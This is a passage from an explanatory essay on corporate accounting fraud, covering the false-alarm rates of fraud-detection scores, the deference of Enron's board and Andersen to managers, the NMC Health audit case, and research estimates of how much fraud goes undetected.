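| F-score above 1 | 34 | 3,613 | 0.9% |
| F-score above 2.45 | 9 | 499 | 1.8% |
| Imaginary test that catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |

Even the imaginary test, far better than any that exists, would be wrong about roughly two in three of the companies it flags. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only 45 of the 9,950 honest companies, or 0.45 per cent.

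The M-score's 3.4 per cent is probably too high. According to *CSI*, LeCompte's summary of a 2011 paper by Beneish, Charles Lee and Craig Nichols, the score flags 14.5 per cent of all companies. That would mean 1,450 flags in this example, and if 25 were correct, the share of correct flags would fall to 1.7 per cent.

In these counts, any company that was never caught is classed as honest. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* points out that researchers can only estimate how much fraud stays hidden, so some of the companies counted as false alarms may have manipulated their accounts.

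One in 200 company-years picked at random would involve manipulation, compared with about one in 56 of those with an F-score above 2.45. A high score can therefore help someone decide where to look first, but it is a weak basis for accusing anyone.

### What a wrong flag costs

Dechow and colleagues expected auditors to accept many false alarms. An auditor who misses a misstatement risks lawsuits, fines and a damaged reputation, while one who wrongly suspects a client may lose only that client's fees.

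Beneish and Vorst (2022), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, weighed the cost of false alarms against the cost of missed frauds for seven models, including the M-score and F-score. Even the best model produced more than 100 false alarms for every fraud it caught. Each false alarm costs much less than a missed fraud, but at that rate the false alarms together cost more. Beneish and Vorst judged all seven models too expensive for auditors, even in groups of companies where misreporting was more common.

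In an example from Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, the newer models screen 10,000 companies, 60 of them fraudulent. They would catch 42 of the frauds and wrongly flag 3,976 other companies, so an audit firm would have to investigate about 95 sound clients for each guilty one.

Beneish told the school that he had once consulted for Andersen and that his model had detected Enron "before the debacle". He said the audit firms' lawyers were unwilling to use such models because they feared lawsuits over clients wrongly flagged as fraudulent. If Beneish is right about Enron, someone working for its auditor had a statistical warning and the firm did not act on it. But he invented the model and was speaking some twenty years later, and it is unclear from his remark whether the partners on the Enron audit ever saw the result. A score like Enron's in 1997 would also have given them little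 to act on, because honest companies often score as high.

The scores are easier for investors to use because they can avoid a suspicious share without investigating the company or accusing anyone. Beneish, Lee and Nichols (2013), in *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns*, found that shares in companies with high M-scores later earned lower returns, even among companies of similar size or with similar accruals. Beneish and Vorst found that only the M-score and, at higher cut-offs, the F-score paid off for investors. Several models could also be worthwhile for regulators, who can open only a limited number of investigations anyway.

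LeCompte also reports that the M-score flagged 12 of the 17 most prominent frauds of 1998 to 2002 before they became public. This is a good result for a formula that flags about one company in seven. But the list includes only frauds that were eventually exposed, and 17 cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely.

### Machine learning

Later researchers let a computer find the pattern in the accounts. Yang Bao and four colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2020 and summarised it in *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). They used the SEC's enforcement releases and all listed American companies from 1991 to 2008, and gave the program 28 raw figures from each set of accounts instead of ratios designed by accountants.

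Frauds are so rare that a program can be right more than 99 per cent of the time by calling every company honest. Bao's team avoided this by discarding most of the honest company-years at random and fitting a simple decision tree to the rest. They repeated this many times, each time giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees had got wrong, and combined the trees. They trained the model on earlier years and tested it on 2003 to 2008. Given one fraudulent and one honest company-year chosen at random, their model ranked the fraudulent one as more suspicious 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for a model using the ratios of Dechow and colleagues and 50 per cent for guessing.

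Critics soon questioned the test. Many frauds last several years, so the same company can appear in both the training data and the test data, and a program may score well by recognising the company. Bao's team had tried to prevent this, but Stephen Walker, a researcher at Berkeley, argued in 2021 that their code had not done so properly and that their result depended on the mistake. The team published a correction and maintained that their model still did better than the older ones. Walker then compared the F-score with another popular machine-learning method, and it did well. Among the companies with the highest predicted risk, ranking by sales growth worked about as well as the complicated methods.

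Newer work tries to forecast misstatements instead of detecting them. *Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024) explains that the M-score and F-score are meant to identify years in which a company has already misreported, while a forecast uses this year's accounts to estimate the risk of misreporting later. An early warning might let an audit committee act before anyone commits fraud.

Parker, Jiang and colleagues tested such forecasts one and two years ahead in *Predicting Material Misstatements Using Machine Learning* (November 2025). Their model uses information about the audit as well as the raw accounts, and updates itself as new data arrive. It beat the older models over both periods. Among the strongest predictors were whether the company was foreign and how much it had set aside for interest and penalties on disputed tax claims. Neither is a sign of fraud in itself, and an auditor could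 not reasonably challenge a client for being foreign.

Other researchers have trained language models on the written parts of annual reports, where managers explain their results. The text may contain clues that the figures lack, such as vague explanations for a sudden gain. However, managers write the text too, and false alarms remain a problem because manipulation is rare. If 0.5 per cent of 10,000 companies manipulate their accounts, a model that wrongly flags one honest company in 50 would produce 199 false alarms and at most 50 correct ones.

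### Invented figures that agree with each other

The M-score works best on careless fraud. For example, the firm whose finance director adds a false sale of 20 might have sold goods for 100 the year before. Those goods cost 60 to make, customers owed the firm 30 at the year end, and its total assets were 200. The table compares an honest repeat of that year with two versions of the fraud, leaving the other four ratios at 1.

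| | Honest year | False sale, still unpaid | False sale, "paid" into an invented bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Owed by customers | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Receivables ratio | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Gross margin ratio | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sales growth ratio | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Accruals ÷ total assets | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| **M-score** | **−2.48** | **−1.62** | **−2.56** |

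The unpaid false sale puts the firm over both cut-offs. If the director also invents the payment, the firm scores lower than it would have with honest accounts. Satyam's managers forged payments in this way, and Wirecard recorded its partners' supposed debts as cash held by a trustee. The F-score has the same weakness because it counts cash as a hard asset, so a large invented bank balance makes a company's assets look harder than they are.

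Disguised transactions can also lower a company's M-score. The score includes accruals, which are profit minus operating cash, to help catch profit that is not matched by cash. For 2000 Enron reported a profit of $979m and net operating cash of $4,779m. (The bankruptcy examiner corrected a narrower figure, $3,010m, which leaves out changes in items such as customers' unpaid bills.) Its accruals were therefore −$3,800m, or about −6 per cent of its assets, which would have taken 0.27 off its M-score. Without the $1.5bn or so of bank loans disguised as operating cash, the reduction would have been only about 0.16.

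Beneish published the weights in 1999, so a finance director can calculate the company's score before releasing the accounts and deliberately change whichever entry is raising it. For instance, recording a false asset as equipment does not raise the asset-quality ratio, which leaves equipment out. Buying another company also provides a respectable explanation for a high score, as Enron's purchase of PGE did for the Cornell students.

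No formula can test a claim that leaves no trace in the accounts. Skilling and other executives hid the troubles of Enron's broadband business, for example, and the journalist Joe Nocera argued that investors could not have discovered the lie however closely they read the figures, according to Talking Biz News' *Nocera has a problem with Gladwell's Enron story* (2007).

Information from outside the company, such as rivals' results, is harder for managers to fake than their own sales. Rice Business' *Company earnings out of sync with industry more likely to misreport* describes a study of SEC enforcement actions from 1970 to 2011 that found more misreporting at companies whose profits did not move with those of their industry. But a company's profits may also differ from its industry's because it has a better product.

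### Did anyone score Wirecard in advance?

There is only weak evidence that anyone used the M-score to detect these frauds before they became public. The blog Frank on Fraud, in a post about a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the M-score caught manipulation at Wirecard before the scandal, but gives no score, date or analyst's name. The same post claims that Enron's M-score rose by 201 per cent in 2000, but a percentage change means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero and mostly negative scores.

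Wirecard's published sales grew by an average of 35 per cent a year between 2014 and 2018. If its other ratios had stayed level, that growth alone would have given it an M-score of −2.17, high enough to be flagged with a cutoff of −2.22 but not with one of −1.78. An honest company with the same growth and level ratios would have scored the same. Wirecard also owned a bank, and analysts do not normally apply the M-score to banks, because sales and money owed by customers mean something different for a lender.

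## Why did directors and auditors defer to the people they were checking?

On 7 February 1999 the audit committee of Enron's board met in London for about 90 minutes. David Duncan, the Andersen partner who ran the Enron account, gave the directors a single page listing the company's main accounting issues, each marked with at least one "H" for high risk. On his own copy he had written that Andersen was "on board" with Enron's practices, but that many "push limits" and that other people could take a different view. His colleague Thomas Bauer later confirmed through a lawyer that Duncan had told the committee this. No director objected or asked for a second opinion.

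The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed 13 of Enron's directors and put this meeting first in a list of more than a dozen warnings to the board. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. The directors therefore had a private warning from an expert almost three years before the bankruptcy.

### What Andersen kept to itself

Andersen's internal view was harsher. Its yearly client reviews put Enron in the "Maximum" risk category for 1999 and 2000, and one comment on the form read "Form over substance transactions". On 5 February 2001 fourteen senior partners met to decide whether to keep the client. They discussed Fastow's two roles, how much he earned from the LJM partnerships, and Enron's mark-to-market profits, which an email about the meeting described as "intelligent gambling". According to the email, they kept Enron because Andersen appeared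 to have the right people and processes to manage the risk.

A week later Andersen briefed the audit committee again. Enron's corporate secretary noted that in some areas accounting rules had not kept up with the company's practices, so that "some interpretation is necessary". The directors told the Senate Subcommittee that Andersen never passed on its misgivings, although the audit committee regularly let the auditors speak without managers in the room. Robert Jaedicke, the committee's chairman, recalled that when he asked the auditors in those sessions how they felt about the deals, they usually said they were comfortable.

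Enron's directors heard a softened version of what their auditors at Andersen thought. Andersen had less excuse than the directors, because its partners plainly saw the dangers in LJM, even if managers hid the Chewco side agreement from them.

### The directors' defence

All 13 directors rejected the charge that they had failed. John Duncan, one of the directors, testified that managers had not told the truth. Herbert Winokur, who chaired the finance committee, called a director's role a part-time job and said nobody could criticise the board for problems hidden from it.

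The Enron directors' defence has some substance. They said that managers never told them about the March 2001 rescue of the Raptors. When managers and lawyers reported Sherron Watkins's letter to the board that October, they described it as anonymous and, by the directors' account, did not mention the Raptors. The directors did not see the letter until Enron had begun to collapse.

The law also protects directors who rely on experts, as the board's lawyer, Neil Eggleston, pointed out in *Taking stock of Enron's board* (Babineck, 2002). Enron was incorporated in Oregon, where directors may rely on reports from officers, lawyers and accountants they reasonably believe to be competent. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, has a similar rule. Without such a rule, few people would agree to sit on a board, because they would have to repeat the work of every specialist the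 company employs. But Oregon withdraws the protection from directors who know something that makes their reliance unwarranted.

The main question is whether "push limits" counts as such knowledge. Jaedicke did not recall hearing the phrase, and he thought Andersen's early involvement in the deals made its judgements safer. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert who testified to the Senate, said that such a warning from an auditor was "a giant red flag". Since Andersen approved the accounting when it gave the warning, the directors could reasonably believe that the accounting was legal, but it is harder to see how they could believe that it was prudent. Andersen's approval also did not settle whether a finance chief should trade with his own company, which any director could judge.

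No court decided whether Enron's directors were liable. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors were grossly negligent when they approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting. A year later Delaware let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and other states followed. Nell Minow, who monitored boards for a living, therefore told Babineck that the odds of any Enron director being liable were "about zero". In 2005, however, ten former directors agreed to pay $13m of their own money toward a $168m settlement with shareholders, and insurers covered the rest.

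### Did the directors lack the knowledge?

Two of the six members of Enron's audit committee had formal accounting training and professional experience, and the Senate Subcommittee thought only one of the six, a cancer specialist, had limited familiarity with complex accounting.

In May 2000 managers presented the first Raptor to the finance committee in five pages that listed three risks: scrutiny of the accounting, a large fall in Enron's share price, and the entity's ability to pay. The corporate secretary's handwritten note says that the deal "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility" (P&L means profit and loss), which was the Raptors' central defect. In April 2001 Winokur asked for a chart of Enron's exposure. It showed that if the share price fell from about $60 to $40 and the entities' assets became worthless, Enron would have to provide about 35m of its own shares.

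Powers and colleagues judged the board less severely than the Senate did. They thought that managers had withheld important information from the directors, and that the directors had not fully appreciated some of what they did receive. The two verdicts differ less than they seem to, because a director may understand every word in the secretary's note and still take it as a technical description of something the auditors have passed. Enron's directors knew enough to see the problem, but they did not apply that knowledge to a proposal that others had already approved.

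Studies of other companies suggest that expertise usually helps. In 2004 Lawrence Abbott, Susan Parker and Gary Peters compared 88 American companies that restated their accounts in the 1990s, without allegations of fraud, with 88 similar companies that did not restate. The audit committees of the companies that restated were less independent, less active and less likely to include a financial expert. Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha made a similar comparison in 2005 of 159 companies that restated their earnings and 159 that did not. Companies with an independent financial expert on the board or audit committee were less likely to restate, but independence without expertise made no measurable difference.

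Neither study proves that the experts prevented misstatements, because well-run companies may find it easier to recruit experts. Most restatements also correct mistakes rather than frauds, and an accountant on the committee may be much better at catching mistakes than frauds. Patrick Badolato, Dain Donelson and Matthew Ege (2014) later found less manipulation of profits where the audit committee combined expertise with high standing relative to the executives, measured by things such as seats on other boards. This fits the idea that an expert must also be willing to confront a powerful manager. Enron is hard to reconcile with that idea, because its audit committee included a former dean of Stanford's business school and a former British cabinet minister, Lord Wakeham, who both had high standing.

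### Minutes per deal

Enron's board held five regular meetings a year. A director on three committees spent perhaps eight hours in session each time, or 40 hours a year. Directors reported spending between two hours and two days preparing for each meeting. The board approved LJM1 during a one-hour telephone meeting, three days after managers faxed the papers. The same call also covered a share split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East.

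The yearly checks on LJM were just as quick. In February 2000 the audit committee spent 15 to 30 minutes going through the eight deals of 1999 with Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, using one sheet of paper that described each deal in ten words or fewer. A year later the committee covered twelve deals in the same amount of time.

Lack of time does not explain why Enron's directors left some documents unread. Enron staff were supposed to fill in an approval form for every LJM deal, usually a few pages long, and no member of the audit committee ever asked to see one. Robert Belfer, a director, received LJM2's sales document in the post as a possible investor and threw it away unread. It listed Michael Kopper and Ben Glisan as part of the fund's management, which the board had not permitted. In May 2000 the finance committee heard that LJM2 had brought in over $2bn of cash flow in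 six months, but nobody asked how Fastow had managed this in the three hours a week he claimed to spend on LJM.

Finding out what Fastow earned should have taken one conversation. In October 2000 Enron's finance committee asked Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, to look into it. He twice asked the company's head of compensation for the outside income of all senior officers, without naming Fastow because he was afraid of starting office gossip. When she did not supply the information, he let the matter drop.

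A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Fastow had made more than $7m, and the board told LeMaistre and John Duncan to telephone him. LeMaistre read from a script that began by thanking Fastow for his willingness to talk. Fastow said he had received $45m, and LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin. The board put Fastow on leave the next day. Enron later disclosed that he had made at least $30m.

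The directors understood the question well enough to ask it in 2000, but LeMaistre did not ask it directly because that would have been embarrassing. The full board also did not routinely meet without managers, so directors had few chances to tell one another that they could not get an answer.

### Fees, pay and favours

In 2000 Enron paid each director cash, shares and options that it valued at about $350,000, two and a half times the average at the 200 largest American companies. Many directors had other ties to the company. John Urquhart earned $493,914 that year as a consultant, and Wakeham received $6,000 a month for consulting. Over five years Enron and Lay gave nearly $600,000 to a cancer centre run first by LeMaistre and then by another director, John Mendelsohn. Babineck counted ten directors with such conflicts among the 15 most recent independent directors, excluding the two who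 joined during the crisis.

Some directors may have been less independent because they depended on managers for fees and had a reason not to annoy them. But fees can't explain why Belfer, the director with the most to lose, was no more inquisitive than the others. His family was among Enron's largest shareholders, and he reportedly lost about $1bn when the shares collapsed. He had far more to gain from reading the LJM2 document than from pleasing Fastow.

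Andersen's fees are a more plausible explanation. Enron paid the firm about $52m in 2000, of which $27m was for consulting and $25m for the audit. Over the years Andersen also billed $5.7m for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals, according to Powers and colleagues, so it was auditing structures that it had helped to design. The directors mostly saw this as an advantage. Enron provided little more than half of one per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9bn, which was a poor reason to endanger the whole firm, but the client mattered far more to the partners who served it in Houston. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his role overseeing the Enron audit, which may have discouraged his colleagues from challenging the client.

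Large studies have not shown that consulting fees generally corrupt audits. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz compared fees at companies that restated their accounts with fees at similar companies between 1995 and 2000. Restatements were not significantly more common where the auditor also designed financial computer systems or did internal audit work, though they had some link to fees for unspecified services. Agrawal and Chadha also found no connection with consulting. But these studies compare one client with another, so they could not detect a pressure that every auditor feels because every client pays.

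An experiment in India tested the same pressure in audits of pollution instead of accounts. In the state of Gujarat, factories normally hire and pay the private auditors who measure their emissions. Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) worked with 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team check some of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Under these rules auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The experiment does not show which change mattered most, but it suggests that auditors who had been reporting false readings knew how to take true ones.

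### Can an honest auditor be biased?

The decision researchers Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002 that most bad audits come from honest people who cannot help reading ambiguous evidence in the client's favour. Loewenstein had helped run an earlier experiment in which pairs of students bargained over a lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. Both students read the same documents and guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a small reward for accuracy. Some pairs learned which side they were on before reading, just as auditors know who the client is before they open the files. In those pairs, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,500 more than the defendants', and 28 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their sides only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 per cent failed to settle.

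In a second experiment, closer to accounting, students received identical information about a company for sale and acted as auditors for either the seller or the buyer. The seller's auditors valued the company more highly. The experimenters then offered a reward for private estimates that came close to the view of impartial experts. The seller's auditors still gave estimates about 30 per cent higher than the buyer's auditors did, which suggests that they believed their own figures.

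The researchers also gave five ambiguous accounting problems to 139 working auditors from a large firm. They asked some to imagine that the company in question had hired them, and others to imagine working for an outsider dealing with it. The first group was on average 30 per cent more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules.

These auditors had only imaginary clients, no colleague reviewing their work and no lawsuit to fear. The risk of a lawsuit might reduce the bias, and so might a reviewer, though a reviewer who works for the same client might leave it intact. Ronald King, an accounting researcher, reported in 2002 that student auditors in a laboratory game developed a bias towards trusting managers, but that belonging to a group with its own norms counteracted it.

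Unconscious bias is a good explanation for generous estimates, such as Andersen's valuation of the Blockbuster venture. It is a poor explanation for the LJM episode, because neither Duncan nor Benjamin Neuhausen, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, had persuaded himself that the arrangement was sound. In May 1999 Neuhausen emailed Duncan that a fund run by Enron's finance chief was a terrible idea with "Conflicts galore", and asked why any director in his or her right mind would approve it. Duncan replied that he "really couldn't agree more".

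### Each approval rested on another

Duncan told Neuhausen that Andersen would accept LJM only if the chief executive and the board approved it first. The board approved it four weeks later, and most directors afterwards defended the decision partly by pointing to the controls around it and to Andersen.

| Overseer | What they passed | Whose judgement they leaned on |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen | Accounting for a fund that its own partners disliked | The board's approval |
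| The board | Fastow's exemption from the code of conduct | Managers' controls, Andersen and the lawyers |
| The audit committee | Each year's list of LJM deals | Causey, who presented the list |
| Causey and Richard Buy, the chief risk officer | Approval forms for individual deals | Each other and the negotiators, since neither judged whether a deal was fair |
| Vinson & Elkins | Watkins's complaint in 2001 | Andersen's accounting |

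The directors believed that Skilling was also approving each deal and reviewing Fastow's pay, but he testified that he had not been required to approve the deals. Despite all the signatures, nobody had judged whether the deals were fair to Enron's shareholders.

People in a large company have to rely on each other's work, and most of the links in this chain look reasonable on their own. But each overseer counted the others' approval as independent evidence. From outside, a deal passed by managers, auditors, lawyers and directors looked as if four parties had examined it. A director could have asked Andersen, for example, whether it would recommend the arrangement rather than merely accept it. According to Duncan's own email, Andersen would not have recommended it.

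### Unanimous votes

Enron's directors described the board as harmonious. They could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had voted against a proposal, and several were close friends of Lay. On many boards, managers quietly withdraw plans that would meet resistance, so unanimous votes alone do not show that directors were too deferential. But there is little sign that Fastow expected resistance. He had approved LJM2's sales document before the board voted, and the investment bank Merrill Lynch released it the following day.

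Robert Campbell, a former chairman of the oil company Sunoco, told the Senate Subcommittee's staff that he would have voted against a scheme like LJM and resigned the next day if his board had approved it, though that is easier to say about another company after it has failed. Still, LeMaistre's caution over Fastow's pay shows how an overseer can treat a question as an accusation. The longer colleagues have trusted a manager, the ruder the question seems. At Olympus, the directors voted unanimously to dismiss Woodford after he asked questions.

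### NMC Health

The most recent full trial over an auditor's deference, held in London, concerned EY's audits of NMC Health, a hospital group based in Abu Dhabi. NMC joined the London stock exchange in 2012 and was worth £8.6bn at its peak in 2018. In December 2019 the short seller Muddy Waters questioned its accounts, and by the following April the company had collapsed with billions of dollars of undisclosed debt. EY had given clean opinions on the accounts for every year from 2012 to 2018. The administrators, who manage an insolvent company for its creditors, sued EY for about £2bn, and the trial opened in May 2025.

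The claimants argued that EY had understood enough to stop its audits. Accounting Today's *EY accused of negligence at £2B trial over NMC Health* reports their claim that EY suspected managers of lying when they said they could not give it access to the general ledger, the central record of a company's transactions, but carried on with the audits. They also alleged that EY agreed to remove auditors who asked for more information and replaced them with people the main shareholders had chosen. *EY Negligently Missed Huge Fraud at Collapsed Hospital Operator* (Tobin, 2025) reports that their barrister, Simon Salzedo, accepted that one wrong audit opinion does not prove negligence, but said that seven in a row were harder to explain away.

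EY denied negligence and called itself a principal target of the fraud. Its lawyers said that "an army of fraudsters" had controlled NMC from top to bottom (Faulkner 2025, *EY Blames 'Army Of Fraudsters' For NMC Health Collapse*). They argued that even a bloodhound would probably have been deceived, alluding to an English judge's remark in 1896 that an auditor is a watchdog, not a bloodhound. This is a serious defence when directors take part in the fraud, because the auditor then has nobody honest to report to inside the company. But it does not fully answer the claim about the ledger, because an auditor who cannot obtain a company's basic records can decline to give a clean opinion without proving fraud.

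NMC Health and EY settled in February 2026, after a 15-week trial but before the judge ruled, with no admission of liability. In May a filing by the administrators showed £105.5m from settled claims. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg Tax that EY had paid this sum, which is about 5 per cent of the amount claimed (*EY Pays Over £100 Million to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim*, 2026). *NMC Health v EY* (Bubb Humfryes, 2026) interprets the low figure as a sign that EY's arguments had serious merit, but adds that the public will never know whether that view was right.

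A settlement is weak evidence either way, since both sides give something up to avoid risk. The administrators had to repay £47.9m to the investors who financed the lawsuit, plus a return of £22.2m, according to NDTV Profit's *EY Pays Over 100 Million Pounds to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim*. That left about £35m of the settlement before other costs.

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, may still answer this question in NMC's case. The administrators' lawyers quoted its provisional report as finding "a complete lack of professional skepticism" in EY's audit of NMC's 2018 accounts, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Slammed EY’s NMC Audit in Early Report, Lawyers Say* (2025). Those lawyers represent EY's opponents. The investigation was still open in March 2026, according to The Irish Times' *EY in UK sets aside record £188m for fines and legal claims* (2026).

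In a simpler case, the regulator did reach a finding and fined Deloitte £6.05m over its audits of the transport company Go-Ahead between 2016 and 2020, as LBC reported in *Deloitte fined £6m by watchdog over Go-Ahead audits*. Two Go-Ahead subsidiaries had wrongly kept more than £30m of public money, and Deloitte had failed to challenge them. The regulator called the company's decisions "clearly questionable". It cut the fine from £11m because Deloitte had cooperated and made admissions.

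## Does oversight fail in these cases, or correct itself late?

Directors, auditors and regulators deferred to managers for years at the five companies, yet every fraud came out. This can be read as slow self-correction, or as a failure of oversight in which the frauds ended for other reasons.

Defenders of oversight can argue that a long deception is hard to sustain. A listed company publishes accounts, borrows from outsiders and has shares that anyone can bet against, so dishonest managers have to keep fooling thousands of people. Hiding a loss also costs money, because the company must pay interest on whatever it borrowed to fill the gap. At Olympus and Wirecard, outsiders with no access to the books raised the right questions. Checks strict enough to stop every fraud at the start might also cost honest companies more than the frauds do, so some delay may be acceptable.

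The critic can reply that overseers with far better access had approved the accounts for years. Satyam's auditors never found the missing cash, and the public learned of it because the chairman confessed. Delay also cost investors money. The invented assets in Parmalat's main shell company grew almost sixfold, and people who bought Parmalat's bonds in those years paid for that growth, although they had chosen neither the managers nor the auditors. A company that runs out of cash will also fail whether or not anyone is checking it, so its collapse doesn't show that oversight worked.

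### How long the frauds lasted and what ended them

| Company | How long the accounts were false | From first prominent public doubt to exposure | What ended the concealment | Who lost most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | At least 4 years | 13 months | Falling share price, then a loss of confidence | Shareholders and lenders |
| Parmalat | At least 4 years | 10 months | An unpaid bond and a bank's fax | Bondholders and banks |
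| Satyam | "Several years", by the chairman's account | 3 weeks | Confession, after shareholders blocked a deal | Shareholders |
| Olympus | About 13 years | 4 months | A magazine article and a new chief executive | Shareholders |
| Wirecard | At least 4 years | 5 years | Banks' replies to the auditor | Shareholders and lenders |

At every company except Wirecard, the fraud was exposed within about a year of the first prominent public doubt. This supports the view that oversight corrects itself, since it suggests that managers cannot hold out for long once outsiders start asking questions. But the questions can come late, as at Olympus, which had kept its losses off its books for 13 years before a magazine asked about its acquisitions. At Wirecard, exposure took five years, and the regulator spent part of that time investigating the critics.

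Lack of cash explains only some of the endings. Enron's debts came due as confidence in the company fell. Parmalat could not repay a bond, but Deloitte had already refused to approve its half-year accounts. Wirecard's fraud ended when banks answered an auditor's question. Ordinary checks worked at Parmalat and Wirecard, but years later than they could have.

### Does a hidden loss always grow?

Suppose three companies each hide a loss of 100 with money borrowed at 5 per cent a year. They differ only in how much spare cash their real business produces to pay down the hidden debt.

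| Spare cash each year | Hidden debt after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 37 | 0 |
| 4 | 106 | 113 | 122 |
| −5 (the business loses money) | 155 | 226 | 316 |

Parmalat, which lost money in South America, was like the company in the last row. Such a company needs new lenders every year, and its fraud ends when they stop lending.

Olympus was closer to the company in the top row. Its high profits on endoscopes let it overpay for other companies and write off the difference, and by 2011 it had done most of this. Without the magazine article and Woodford's letters, the fraud might well have ended unnoticed, leaving the accounts accurate and shareholders unaware of where the money had gone. A hidden loss therefore forces exposure only if it costs more than the real business can pay.

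### Who uncovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750m in assets. They drew the cases from investors' lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, leaving out those that were dismissed or settled for less than $3m. They read about 800 news articles for each case to find out who first exposed it. At Enron they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, whose letter came almost a year later.

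About a third of the frauds came out through the company's own governance, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Outsiders or employees revealed the other 152. Short sellers often hide their role, so the researchers credited them with exposing a fraud whenever bets against the company had risen unusually sharply in the three months before the news broke.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
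|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for energy or health care | 13% |
| External auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Journalists gain more from exposing a big company, and giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements raised the journalists' share to 24 per cent and lowered the auditors' to 7 per cent.

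Auditors have better access to a company's records than anyone in the table except employees, so their low share suggests that access was not the main obstacle. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within months, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud somebody else revealed. Of the employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

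Financial rewards made employees more likely to reveal fraud. Under American law, whistleblowers receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers from a company that has cheated it, which happens most often in health care. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry and 14 per cent elsewhere. The successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7m each.

The auditors' share rose from 6 per cent to 24 per cent after the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. New rules and fear of sharing Andersen's fate may each explain some of the rise. Either way, auditors found more once they had stronger reasons to look. This fits the view that overseers could often have understood more than they acted on, although the table omits frauds that auditors quietly stopped before the public heard of them.

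### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, surveys its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, internal audit 15 per cent, management review 13 per cent and external audit 2 per cent. More than half of the tips came from employees.

The typical fraud lasted 12 months, while falsified accounts typically went undetected for 24 months. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. Only 5 per cent of frauds ran for more than five years, so Olympus was an extreme case.

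These figures come from examiners, who each described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, provided the investigation had finished and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. About 22 per cent of respondents were internal auditors and 2 per cent external auditors, which may have lowered the share of detections credited to external auditors. Most of the cases involved theft by staff, and only 6 per cent involved false accounts. The 2 per cent detection figure for external auditors is therefore a poor guide to how often they catch frauds like Parmalat's.

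ACFE also publishes an estimate that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud. This is the examiners' opinion, not a measurement.

### How much fraud never comes out

If regulators catch 3 per cent of companies cheating, the true share could be 3 per cent, with all of them caught, or 30 per cent, with nine out of ten escaping. The caught cases alone cannot show which is true. *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) therefore adds an assumption about the discovery rate, which one version of its model sets at 30 per cent on average.

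In their later paper, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to measure the discovery rate. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American companies in 2001. When it collapsed, those companies had to find new auditors, who had reason to look for problems they might otherwise inherit. Journalists and short sellers were also searching Andersen's former clients for the next Enron. The researchers compared these companies with other auditors' clients up to the end of 2003. They counted only frauds that had begun before December 2001, so the managers could not have planned for the extra scrutiny.

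For frauds that auditors exposed, the published results imply the following counts.

| | Former Andersen clients | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 353 | 2,404 |
| Frauds exposed | 7 | 14 |
| Share of companies | 1.98% | 0.58% |

If both groups cheated equally often, and the extra scrutiny found every fraud among Andersen's former clients, then ordinary scrutiny would find 0.58 ÷ 1.98, or 29 per cent, of such frauds. The same calculation gives 34 per cent for restatements, 47 per cent for investors' lawsuits and 52 per cent for SEC enforcement cases. The researchers' best estimate, which combines auditor-exposed frauds with restatements, is 33 per cent, with a range of 24 to 45 per cent.

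In an average year, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing by 0.33 gives the paper's main estimate that 10 per cent of large companies commit securities fraud each year, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent.

The estimate has several weak points:

- **Few cases.** If two of the seven frauds at former Andersen clients had happened at other companies instead, the 29 per cent would have become 47.
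- **A borrowed rate.** The 10 per cent figure applies a discovery rate from auditor-exposed frauds and restatements to investors' lawsuits. With the lawsuits' own rate of 47 per cent, it falls to about 7 per cent.
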